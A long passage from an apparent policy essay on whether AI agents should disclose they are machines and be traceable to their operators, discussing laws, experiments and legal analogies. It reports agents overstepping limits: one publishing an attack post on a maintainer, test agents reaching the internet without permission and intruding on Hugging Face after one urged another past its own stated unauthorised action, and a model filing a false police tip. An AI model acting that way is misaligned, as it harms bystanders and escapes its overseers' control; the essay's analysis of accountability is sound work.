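All this assumes that an agent has no interests to protect, and some philosophers question whether that will always be true. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites several who think an AI system might matter morally even without being conscious. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain, whose developers secretly monitor her behaviour and thoughts throughout training. They think this would probably wrong her, much as total surveillance wrongs the citizens of a totalitarian state. Some people already treat AI companions as if they deserved privacy. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes a user who set up an email channel partly so that she wouldn't have to read her agent's letters. Another user rarely interfered with her agent's diaries, but stepped in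 as soon as it revealed her occupation on a public forum.

Today's systems probably don't have interests of this kind, which seems to be the mainstream academic view. Even if a future system did, it might still have to identify itself, just as people do at a bank. Emma's complaint is about someone reading her thoughts without her consent, so it counts more against detailed logs of an agent's reasoning than against a label identifying the agent.

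### Does the duty depend on the actor or the activity?

A duty is actor-based if it applies to AI agents because of what they are, and activity-based if it applies to anyone who does a certain thing. The test is whether the duty changes when someone else does the same act. Opening a bank account requires identification whether a person or an agent fills in the form, so that duty is activity-based. If an agent has to identify itself to post a restaurant review and a person doesn't, the duty is actor-based.

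*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that permission should depend on the activity, so if users may do something, their agents should normally be allowed to do it too. But the agent should also identify itself and whoever it acts for, which a person doing the same thing might not have to do. By default, however, the agent could show only that someone has authorised it, without naming that person. The proposal would also require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, because otherwise users can't tell when a site is obstructing their agents.

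Other proposals depend more on the activity. *How to Count AIs* considers a licensing system for agents in high-stakes areas such as cybersecurity, finance and medicine. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could flag significant actions, such as when an agent transfers sensitive information. Rules like these can build on reasons that already apply to people. A rule that covers everyone who does the activity also removes the need to work out whether software did it.

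But an activity-based rule can also be much too broad. South Korea's rule applied to posting on a popular website. A similar rule aimed at AI agents would take away the anonymity of every human who posts there. An actor-based rule avoids this, at least for people who don't use agents.

People who use agents may lose their anonymity if agents must reveal their users. McIntyre paid a printer to make extra copies of her leaflet, and her son and a friend put some on car windscreens. She still had the right to leave her name off. It's not obvious why people should lose that right when their help comes from software, unless software differs from a printer or a friend in some way that matters. One possible difference is that someone could have stopped her son in the car park and asked who sent him.

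The disclosure duty is easier to justify on actor-based grounds. It can only be actor-based, because it consists of telling people what kind of actor they are dealing with. It also takes little anonymity from someone in McIntyre's position, because a notice that software posted the leaflet doesn't reveal to the school official who wrote it.

The traceability duty does make her identifiable, even if only a court can ask for her name. People usually have such a duty only when they do certain things, and the Korean judges rejected one that covered nearly everything people posted on major websites. A rule that made every agent traceable to its user, whatever the agent was doing, would need a justification that outweighs the user's reasons for staying unnamed.

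## The argument that an agent cannot answer for itself

The most common justification is accountability. If an AI agent ruins someone's reputation or loses their money, it can't pay damages or go to prison, so the victim needs to find whoever runs it. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. When an act harms someone, somebody should have to answer for it.
2. Others can sue, punish or shame a person who does harm. They can't do any of this to an AI agent, so its operator has to answer instead.
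3. The operator can answer only if someone can find them.
4. So AI agents should be traceable to their operators.

"Answer" has to mean explaining what happened, and paying or accepting punishment only where the law requires it, because the law often leaves a loss with the victim when nobody was at fault. The conclusion supports only one of the four duties, traceability.

### Why a human agent may hide whom they act for

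An old legal rule supports the claim that software differs from people here. In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law that courts often follow, allows an agent of this kind to conceal that a principal exists.

Suppose a property developer wants to buy a farm, but expects the farmer to raise the price for a developer. She sends Mr Ortiz, who signs the contract in his own name. Under section 6.03 of the Restatement, the contract binds the farmer and Ortiz, and normally the developer too. The farmer doesn't need to know about the developer, because he can sue Ortiz if he isn't paid.

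If the developer sends an AI agent instead, the farmer has nobody to sue until he finds her. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, in which one "person" agrees to act for another. Software isn't a legal person and has no money of its own. Ortiz can keep quiet about his principal because he is personally liable, and that reason doesn't apply to an AI agent. The rule that makes him liable covers only contracts, but a human agent is also personally liable for wrongs such as defamation, and an AI agent isn't.

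However, the farmer only needs someone to sue, and it needn't be the developer. If the agent's provider promised to honour any contract the agent made, up to the price of the farm, the farmer would be at least as safe as he was with Ortiz, even if the developer stayed unnamed. So the rule supports a weaker conclusion than the argument's, that an agent should be traceable to its operator unless somebody the counterparty already knows guarantees its contracts. An airline that takes full payment before issuing a ticket may need neither traceability nor a guarantee.

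### Who knew what in three incidents

An operator can answer for an agent only if someone finds them. Three incidents in 2026 show that the operator may be hiding, may not know that their agent did anything, or may be the only one who knows.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small code improvement that Willison (2026) thought was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

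Shambaugh had no doubt that software had written the post, but he couldn't find out who ran it or whether that person had ordered the attack. Days later nobody had claimed the agent, and Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator came forward later that month but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a social experiment, apologised, and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. Shambaugh noted that the operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

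Shambaugh therefore got an explanation but no name. A court might still have got the name from the companies that hosted the agent's accounts, as courts sometimes do with anonymous human authors. But it might not have been able to get the agent's own records. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server it ran on.

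Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes another case in which the victim knew it was dealing with agents. An autonomous agent system had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct what the intruder did, but it didn't know which model powered the agents, or whether that model ran on a company's servers or on someone's own machines. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

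OpenAI knew even less. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day, about a week after the height of the attack, it found that the intruders were agents it had been testing. It announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

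OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was.

A traceability duty probably wouldn't have sped things up much. OpenAI never meant these agents to reach the internet, so it would have had no reason to give them identifiers for use there. The public learned the operator's name because OpenAI searched its own records and published what it found.

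On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model indicated that it might know something about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

The police learned about the tip on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

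A right to ask who ran the agent would not have helped the police in July, because they didn't know to ask. Even knowing who ran it might not have led them to a culprit. Police often accept anonymous tips because witnesses may fear revenge. A person who knowingly sends a false tip usually commits a crime, but Claude can't commit one, and its operators probably didn't know about the tip when it was sent.

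### Why not trace everyone?

An anonymous person can't answer for anything either until someone finds them. If that were enough to justify a traceability duty for agents, it would also justify one for people, including South Korea's real-name rule. The argument needs some further difference between people and agents.

The three incidents suggest a reason to give agents transparency duties that people do not have. Someone who writes a vicious anonymous post knows that they wrote it and risks being found out. That risk probably restrains many people, even those who are never caught. An agent has nothing to lose, and its operator, who does, may not know what it did. As far as the published accounts show, nobody knew on 17 July whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

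This is a good reason to treat agents differently, but it supports duties beyond traceability. If operators often don't know what their agents have done, they need to keep logs, check them, and tell the people affected without waiting to be asked, because often nobody will ask.

### Which agent is "the" agent?

Tracing an act to "the agent" that did it assumes someone can tell where one agent ends and another begins. The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' activity before and during the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini reports that they found about 1,200 agents communicating on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack. The 700 joined gradually, and many ran on the same model. They could count as 700 agents, one swarm, or one OpenAI experiment that went wrong.

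*How to Count AIs* gives a more complicated example, set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the one that approved the connection. It's unclear whether the original Claude and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

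How agents are counted often doesn't matter for thin identity, the link from an act to a human. All 700 agents lead to OpenAI, however anyone counts them. Counting matters more when agents that work for different people act together, because an investigator must avoid blaming one agent's user for what another agent did. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue that an ID system should record how agents descend from one another and who authorised them, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

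*How to Count AIs* distinguishes this from "thick identity", which means sorting AI systems into separate, lasting agents with stable and coherent goals. It argues that the law will need thick identity because people can't foresee or control everything their agents do, so penalties for people won't prevent enough harm. The law would have to penalise the agents directly, for instance by taking away money or computing power they need for their goals. This works only if the penalty falls on the right agent.

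The Hugging Face incident shows how hard that would be. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent noted in its written reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. Its apparent goal had changed within minutes, but a serial number would have stayed the same. Other agents read the same board and declined to join in. An investigator could use serial numbers to tell the agents apart, but not to identify units with stable goals.

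*How to Count AIs* proposes that agents should sort themselves into "A-corps", companies that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could own property and face lawsuits, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. An AI system in charge of the company's money would have a strong reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies run by systems with conflicting goals would waste their money and fail, so the survivors would tend to act like single agents.

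This prediction about how a market of AI-run companies would stabilize could easily be wrong. Kolt doubts that incentives and enforcement will work well on systems that act extremely fast and make decisions people can't interpret. Hadfield and her colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a form of legal personhood for AI agents and that Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. They worry that people could use such entities to escape liability.

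If A-corps worked, an agent with its own assets would be in much the same position as Ortiz. A counterparty could sue it without knowing who owned it, which would weaken the case for tracing the owner. But the proposal still requires identifiable owners, partly so they can answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For today's agents, which own nothing, the accountability argument requires only thin identity.

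### Don't providers already have the logs?

Providers keep records of what many agents do, so a new duty may be unnecessary. In July and October, the company running the agents uncovered what they had done.

But logs help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth case from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

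So the evidence of the January case existed for months before anyone found it, and an outsider would have had an even harder time finding it. Before 21 July, Hugging Face couldn't have known which company's logs to ask for, or whether any company had them. An identifier that named only the provider would solve much of this problem without revealing the user, at least for agents that carry one.

The matplotlib case is harder because the agent's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. If someone runs a freely available model on their own computer, there may be no provider logs at all. Providers' logs are most useful when the provider is also the operator, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and least useful when the operator is a private person who wants to stay hidden.

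### Operators who can't or won't pay

A name may not help the victim much if the person named has no money or lives in a country where the victim can't enforce a judgment. Traceability would then reduce every honest user's privacy without getting the victim any compensation.

The same is true of human wrongdoers, and nobody concludes that the police should stop looking for poor or foreign ones. Victims also want things other than money. Shambaugh might have wanted someone to switch the agent off in the six days after the post appeared, and a penniless operator could have done that as easily as a rich one. If an operator lives abroad but uses an American provider, the provider can close the account. A name also lets investigators connect several incidents to one person. (Operators who give a false name, or ignore the rule completely, are a separate problem.)

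Traceability alone doesn't compensate someone who has lost their savings. Someone with enough money to compensate them must also be liable. The law could require operators to carry insurance or leave a deposit before their agents do anything risky. It could also make the provider pay.

### Making the provider pay instead

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if the victim can't prove the company was careless. If this rule applied to AI agents, it could achieve much of what traceability is meant to achieve. Providers usually have more money than users, and they can change how the model behaves. The victim wouldn't need to find the user, so someone in Margaret McIntyre's position could keep her name private.

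It would also settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions, which identification does not. Warner's AI AGENT Act would make providers keep auditable records in real time, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't answer that question. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than she expected, everybody may know whose agent it was and still disagree about who should pay.

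Under a strict liability rule, a victim still has to know which provider to sue. Courts have occasionally made exceptions. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy sue its manufacturers, with each liable for damages in proportion to its market share. But those companies had all sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in how carefully their providers train and monitor them, so assigning damages by market share would make careful providers pay for harm caused by careless ones. Strict liability would therefore work much better if each agent carried at least an identifier for its provider.

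Strict liability would be hard to apply to the agent MJ Rathbun, since several companies supplied the models and the operator put the system together. Making them all pay could be unfair if none of them could see what the agent was doing, and whoever releases a free model has even less control over its use. Strict liability also seems wrong as the only remedy when a user deliberately sends an agent to defraud people, because the user could let the provider pay for the harm and do it again.

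Providers would expect this and try to recover the money from such users. They would probably check customers' names before letting them run agents that could cause expensive harm. Strict liability might then produce much the same records of names as a traceability duty, except that each company would decide whom to check and how long to keep the records.

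## The argument from deception and numbers

The argument from deception supports transparency even when an agent does no harm. When Google's Duplex phones a restaurant to book a table, the restaurant usually loses nothing, because a customer turns up and pays. Many people still objected to the calls because whoever picked up the phone would think they were talking to another person.

A related argument is that one operator can send out thousands of agents that look like thousands of different people. Unlike the restaurant employee, who mistakes an agent for a person, an official who reads ten thousand comments from one operator misjudges how many people hold an opinion.

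### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass for people to forged banknotes. A shopkeeper who unknowingly accepts and spends a forged note may lose nothing, but forgery is still a serious crime because money works only while people can trust it. Dennett thought that conversation and democracy depend on similar trust. People find it hard not to treat a fluent speaker as someone with beliefs and wishes, and he feared that powerful companies and governments would exploit this. He wanted severe penalties both for making counterfeit people and for passing them on.

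The computer scientist Toby Walsh had already proposed a rule in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016). The name alludes to a British law of 1865 that required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Under Walsh's rule, an autonomous system should be unlikely to be mistaken for anything else and should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Stanford HAI calls this very similar to the shibboleth rule, though the shibboleth rule applies only when somebody asks.

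The deception argument works only if people often mistake agents for humans and the mistake matters to them. The first condition is easy to support. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges chose it over the real human 73% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then.

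An episode on Reddit suggests that the mistake matters too. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly testing AI-written comments there. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Nobody lost money, and some members had found the comments convincing. Many were still furious, seemingly partly because they had given their time and sympathy to someone who didn't exist.

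But concealment isn't always wrong. Mr Ortiz didn't have to tell the farmer whom he was buying for, although the farmer would have loved to know. Stanford HAI raises a harder case, a crisis counsellor whose help works only if the caller believes it is human. Matan Rubin and colleagues found some support for this premise in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Concealment might therefore help the caller in the short run, but the result also suggests that callers care whether the counsellor is human, which is the fact it would be hiding.

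An agent that denies being a machine to someone who sincerely asks has lied, and a duty to answer truthfully needs little further defence. The case for a duty to volunteer that it is a machine depends on what people assume when nobody tells them. Most people who answer the telephone still assume the caller is human. Many who open a chat window on a shop's website probably don't assume they are talking to a human, and if that attitude spreads, the case for volunteering gets weaker.

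The argument also applies only where there is a person to deceive. When an agent books a flight through an airline's website, the server has no beliefs about whether its visitor is human, so it cannot be deceived. If the airline has a good reason to want a label there, it must be something other than preventing deception.

### What people do when they know

Several experiments have tested whether disclosure changes what people do. In the best-known, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to get a sales call from a chatbot or a human employee. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, its sales fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and judged it less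 knowledgeable and less empathetic.

This shows that the information mattered to customers, but not that it improved their decisions, since the offer was the same. It also shows why a seller would be reluctant to disclose it voluntarily.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, describes another experiment from the same year. About 700 people played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate with the other or betray them. Some played with a bot and others with a person, and the researchers misled some of them about which it was. Bots that people took for humans got more cooperation than real humans did. That advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot.

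People may now mind talking to an AI less, at least when they want something from it. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines who were interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The agent told applicants that it was an AI, and about 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to one. Interviews with the agent led to 12% more job offers, and when applicants could choose, 78% chose the agent. Since the agent always disclosed that it was an AI, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. Job applicants also have more reason to stay on the line than people who get an unexpected sales call.

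Labels seem to do less against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and others saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved.

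Disclosure lets people stop engaging with an agent, and in some settings many do. It seems to protect people much less if they stay and read the agent's argument. Disclosure therefore addresses the complaint on Reddit, which was about not having the choice, better than it addresses Dennett's fear of mass manipulation.

### When one operator looks like a crowd

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked the public whether it should repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites' traffic over others'. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

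About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal funded by large broadband companies. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the firms made up the responses and submitted them under real people's names. The campaign spent $4.2 million on these comments, or about 50 cents each. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Another 9.3 million fake comments, submitted under invented names, supported the rules. One 19-year-old college student used a program to submit 7.7 million of those.

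Officials are supposed to weigh the reasons people give in a consultation, not count responses as votes, but both campaigns plainly thought a big number would help. Petitions, restaurant reviews and free trials limited to one per customer also depend on counting people. Usually nobody checks who is taking part. The count stays roughly accurate because each person has to spend a few minutes taking part, and an operator with thousands of agents doesn't have to spend that time.

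In 2017 analysts could get around some of the fraud because so many comments repeated the same text. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, picked out about 800,000 comments with unique wording and found in *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) that 99.7% of them opposed repeal. The next year, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that this method wouldn't last. He used GPT-2, a language model that is very primitive by today's standards, to write 1,001 distinct comments for a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all submissions, and he withdrew them afterwards. People he asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance.

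A disclosure duty would do little about this. The student would have ignored it, and officials who threw out every labelled comment would also lose the views of honest people who had used an agent to help them write. Officials need to know which comments come from the same operator. That depends on linkability, which is how easily others can recognise separate actions as coming from one source. If all of one operator's agents shared an identifier, officials could link their comments without knowing the operator's name, as long as the operator couldn't get a thousand identifiers. Preventing that requires some check that each identifier belongs to a different person, which would involve proofs of being human.

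It is also unclear whether the duty should bind only AI agents. None of the fake comments in 2017 required an agent, and the marketing firms produced 8.5 million of them with ordinary business methods. A rule against submitting comments in other people's names would apply equally to a firm, a student and an agent. Agents make such fraud cheaper and harder to spot, which is a reason to enforce that rule more strictly but not obviously a reason to add a separate rule for agents.

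### What the laws make an agent reveal

Four laws and bills draw on these arguments. The first two are mainly about deceiving people, and the others are mainly about crawlers.

| Law or bill | Status | What triggers the duty | What the other side must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's BOT Act | In force since July 2019 | Using a bot online to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote | That it is a bot |
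| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Supplying an AI system meant to interact directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | That they are dealing with an AI system |
| New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act | Passed the legislature in June 2026, unsigned on 13 October | Accessing a news site with software; penalties apply only if an undisclosed crawler burdens the site or costs it money | The software, its version, the company behind it and every possible use of the content |
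| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915 | Introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026 | Accessing a site in a way likely to burden it, or posing as a human visitor for generative AI | The bot's identity and purpose |

California's law applies only when someone intends both to hide that a bot is artificial and to deceive people about the content of its message. A chatbot that hid that it was a bot while offering a genuine loan might be legal. The law covers only online communication, so it probably doesn't reach Duplex's phone calls. It wouldn't have covered the FCC comments either, because it is limited to sales and elections, and the comments were submitted to a consultation.

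The EU's duty is broader and falls on providers, who must design their systems to inform people. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the date this duty applies. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but kept the substance of the transparency duties. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the only transparency duty with a grace period was the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

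The Act doesn't mention agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that Article 50(1) covers them if they can interact with people while carrying out a task, such as making a booking or negotiating a contract. Providers often can't predict whether an agent will do so, in which case it should disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, called this a meaningful expansion of the duty.

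One sentence in the guidelines goes much further, saying that agents must disclose both their artificial nature and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". An agent would then have to name its user immediately, without any lawful demand, which is stricter than the rule for Mr Ortiz. But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and elsewhere the guidelines describe the notice the same way. The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it might well decide that Article 50(1) doesn't require agents to name their users, since the article doesn't mention users.

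The European Commission is stricter about the form of disclosure than most existing labels suggest. Calling the agent an "assistant" isn't enough, and neither is a notice in the terms and conditions. A machine-readable mark that people can't see isn't enough by itself, so the signature on ChatGPT's requests wouldn't meet the duty when the agent is dealing with a person. Exchanges purely between pieces of software are exempt, as one would expect from a law against deceiving people. An agent that books through an airline's website without reaching any staff may therefore have no duty to the airline under Article 50(1).

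### Why publishers want crawlers to identify themselves

The crawler bills need another justification, and publishers offer a version of the argument from numbers. A news site can let a person read an article free because she may see the advertisements or subscribe, but one crawler can copy the whole site for millions of people who never visit. Government Technology quotes Tim Kennedy, the president of Advance Media New York, as saying that bots cost publishers money in defensive technology and lost revenue. *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists many publishers among the federal bill's supporters, along with Bria, an AI developer that wants the rule to apply to itself.

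The bill that the New York State Assembly passed would require a crawler to give its product name, version and company in its user-agent string. It would also have to state every use that someone could make of the content. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, doubt that all of this can fit in the string, although the bill seems to allow the purpose to go in any format the publisher can access. Since "crawler" includes AI agents, an agent that fetches a single article for its user would have to disclose all this too. An undisclosed visit would break the law only if it burdened the site or caused economic harm, and penalties could reach $15,000 a day for each violation.

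The company behind the software is usually the provider, so the string wouldn't reveal the user. But the New York bill also contains something close to a traceability duty. Before suing anyone, a publisher could get a subpoena ordering an internet service provider to identify an alleged violator, as far as its records allow. California's law and Article 50(1) don't give the other party that power. Neither does the US House bill, which leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general.

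The federal bill could still affect users' own agents more than the New York one, because it covers every kind of website. Its ban on bots posing as human visitors might apply to Comet, and a court could have to decide whether a user-agent string like Chrome's is an intentional disguise or normal browser behavior. The bill is with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

### Can a bot label unmask a person?

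In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued that enforcing a duty to say "I am a machine" could expose people's identities, even though the duty doesn't require anyone to give a name. Suppose an anonymous, unlabelled account criticises the police every day and somebody reports it as a bot. If a person writes the posts, the easiest way for her to prove it is to reveal who she is. If the account is a bot, officials have to find its operator before they can impose a fine. Either way, enforcement leads the authorities to the speaker's name, and Margaret McIntyre had a right to withhold hers.

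Lamo and Calo also pointed out that people speak through bots. Someone who programs an account to post strange poems may want readers to wonder what wrote them, and a compulsory label would spoil the work.

California's legislature dealt with part of the problem before it passed the BOT Act by removing a requirement that platforms investigate accounts users reported as bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected to it. The remaining duty applies only where there is intent to deceive. Its commercial half is fairly secure legally, because US courts let states require sellers to disclose plain facts about what they sell. The election half is less secure, because McIntyre's leaflet was also an attempt to influence a vote.

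The EU's approach avoids more of the difficulty because a regulator doesn't need to know who uses a provider's agent to test whether it discloses that it is an AI. This works well for ChatGPT but badly for an agent a hobbyist built at home, because the regulator would have to find the user to find the person responsible for the design.

A platform could also label accounts as AI based on technical evidence, without asking for names. Some labels would be wrong, and a person mislabeled as an AI would have to either accept the label or prove she is human. She would need a way to prove it anonymously.

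New York's subpoena threatens anonymity much more directly than anything in California's law. In *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*, Alajaji and Noble (2026) argue for the veto that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other groups want, because the bill would let publishers unmask people without showing any misconduct or injury. As an example of useful anonymous crawling, EFF cites The Markup, a news site that used crawlers posing as ordinary Firefox browsers to learn how Amazon ranked its own brands in search results. Amazon could have shown the crawlers different results if they had identified themselves.

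New York's bill wouldn't have stopped that investigation, because Amazon isn't a news site. But it could affect a researcher who collects a newspaper's articles to study its bias. The newspaper could allege a violation and seek a subpoena for her name, and Martinez and colleagues note that nothing in the bill appears to limit what the newspaper does with the name. They see some judicial oversight, but the bill simply requires the court clerk to issue the subpoena within a reasonable time.

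Hochul's reasons for vetoing another AI bill in November may hint at how she would see the objection. That bill would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that Hochul thought it too broad and worried that it would restrict artistic expression. The comparison is limited because the crawler bill regulates access to websites, not what anyone publishes.

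Legislators could answer most of the objection to the subpoena by changing the procedure. When someone sues an anonymous author for defamation, many American courts follow a 2001 New Jersey decision, *Dendrite v. Doe*. The person suing must try to notify the author, who can object anonymously, and must produce evidence for each part of the claim before the court orders anyone to identify the author. Under a similar rule, the newspaper would have to show that the crawler had burdened its site or cost it money before learning who the researcher was.

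## Vehicle registration: a number in public, a name in a file

Anyone in the street can read a car's number plate, but only an official register links the number to the owner, and the law limits who may consult it. In the terms used here for agents, the plate is a pseudonym that fulfils the identification duty, and the register fulfils the traceability duty.

The earliest plates revealed much more about the owner. In August 1893 the Paris police ordered motor vehicles to carry a metal plate with a number and the owner's name and address. New York was the first American state to require registration. Its law of April 1901 made owners put their initials on the back of the vehicle in letters at least three inches high, Ott writes on History.com. New York had licensed 1,566 vehicles by the following April, and Time reports that the system began to fail because too many owners had the same initials.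 In May 1903 the state switched to numbers. That year Massachusetts became the first state to issue the plates itself, and by 1918 all 48 states did.

Cars needed numbers because they were fast and heavy enough for a driver to kill someone and be out of sight before anyone knew who was driving. A witness who saw the car for two seconds could still remember a short number. Cabs had carried numbers for a similar reason, and the Delaware DMV's history of licence plates mentions a fictional example from *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. Sherlock Holmes loses sight of a cab but catches its number, which he uses to find the cabman. The cabman knows only that his passenger claimed to be Sherlock Holmes.

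Real plates have the same weakness, because a plate identifies a vehicle, and the registered owner may not be the driver. In *United States v. Porter* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit describes a Mississippi police officer who checked a plate and got two names, "James Stewart" and "E.L. Porter". Britain deals with this by requiring a car's registered keeper to tell the police who was driving.

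### A murder and a new law

In July 1989 an obsessed fan shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at the door of her home in Los Angeles. He had hired a detective agency, which got her address from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Senator Barbara Boxer told the Senate in 1993 that in 34 states anyone with a plate number and a few dollars could buy the owner's name and home address. States also sold the records in bulk, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) that Wisconsin made about $8 million a year this way.

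Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994. EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* explains that the law bars state motor-vehicle departments, their staff and their contractors from releasing personal information from their records, and lets people sue if someone releases theirs illegally. *Title 18, § 2721* of the U.S. Code lists many exceptions, including disclosures for vehicle safety and theft, and to government agencies, insurers and people involved in a lawsuit. A department normally needs a person's express consent to release their photograph, Social Security number or medical details, though the State of Maryland's *Federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* notes that some exceptions apply here too.

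Licensed private investigators can still get an address, but only for a purpose the Act permits. Anyone who resells the data must record who received it and why, and keep that record for five years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of *Title 18, §2721*. At first, states could also sell drivers' details to marketers unless the drivers objected, but Congress later required the drivers' permission.

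The Act doesn't require a judge to approve each request, so it protects names much less than the *Dendrite* procedure for anonymous authors. A stalker might still get an address by lying about his purpose, but he now has to break the law to do it, and he leaves a record.

### Cameras that read every plate

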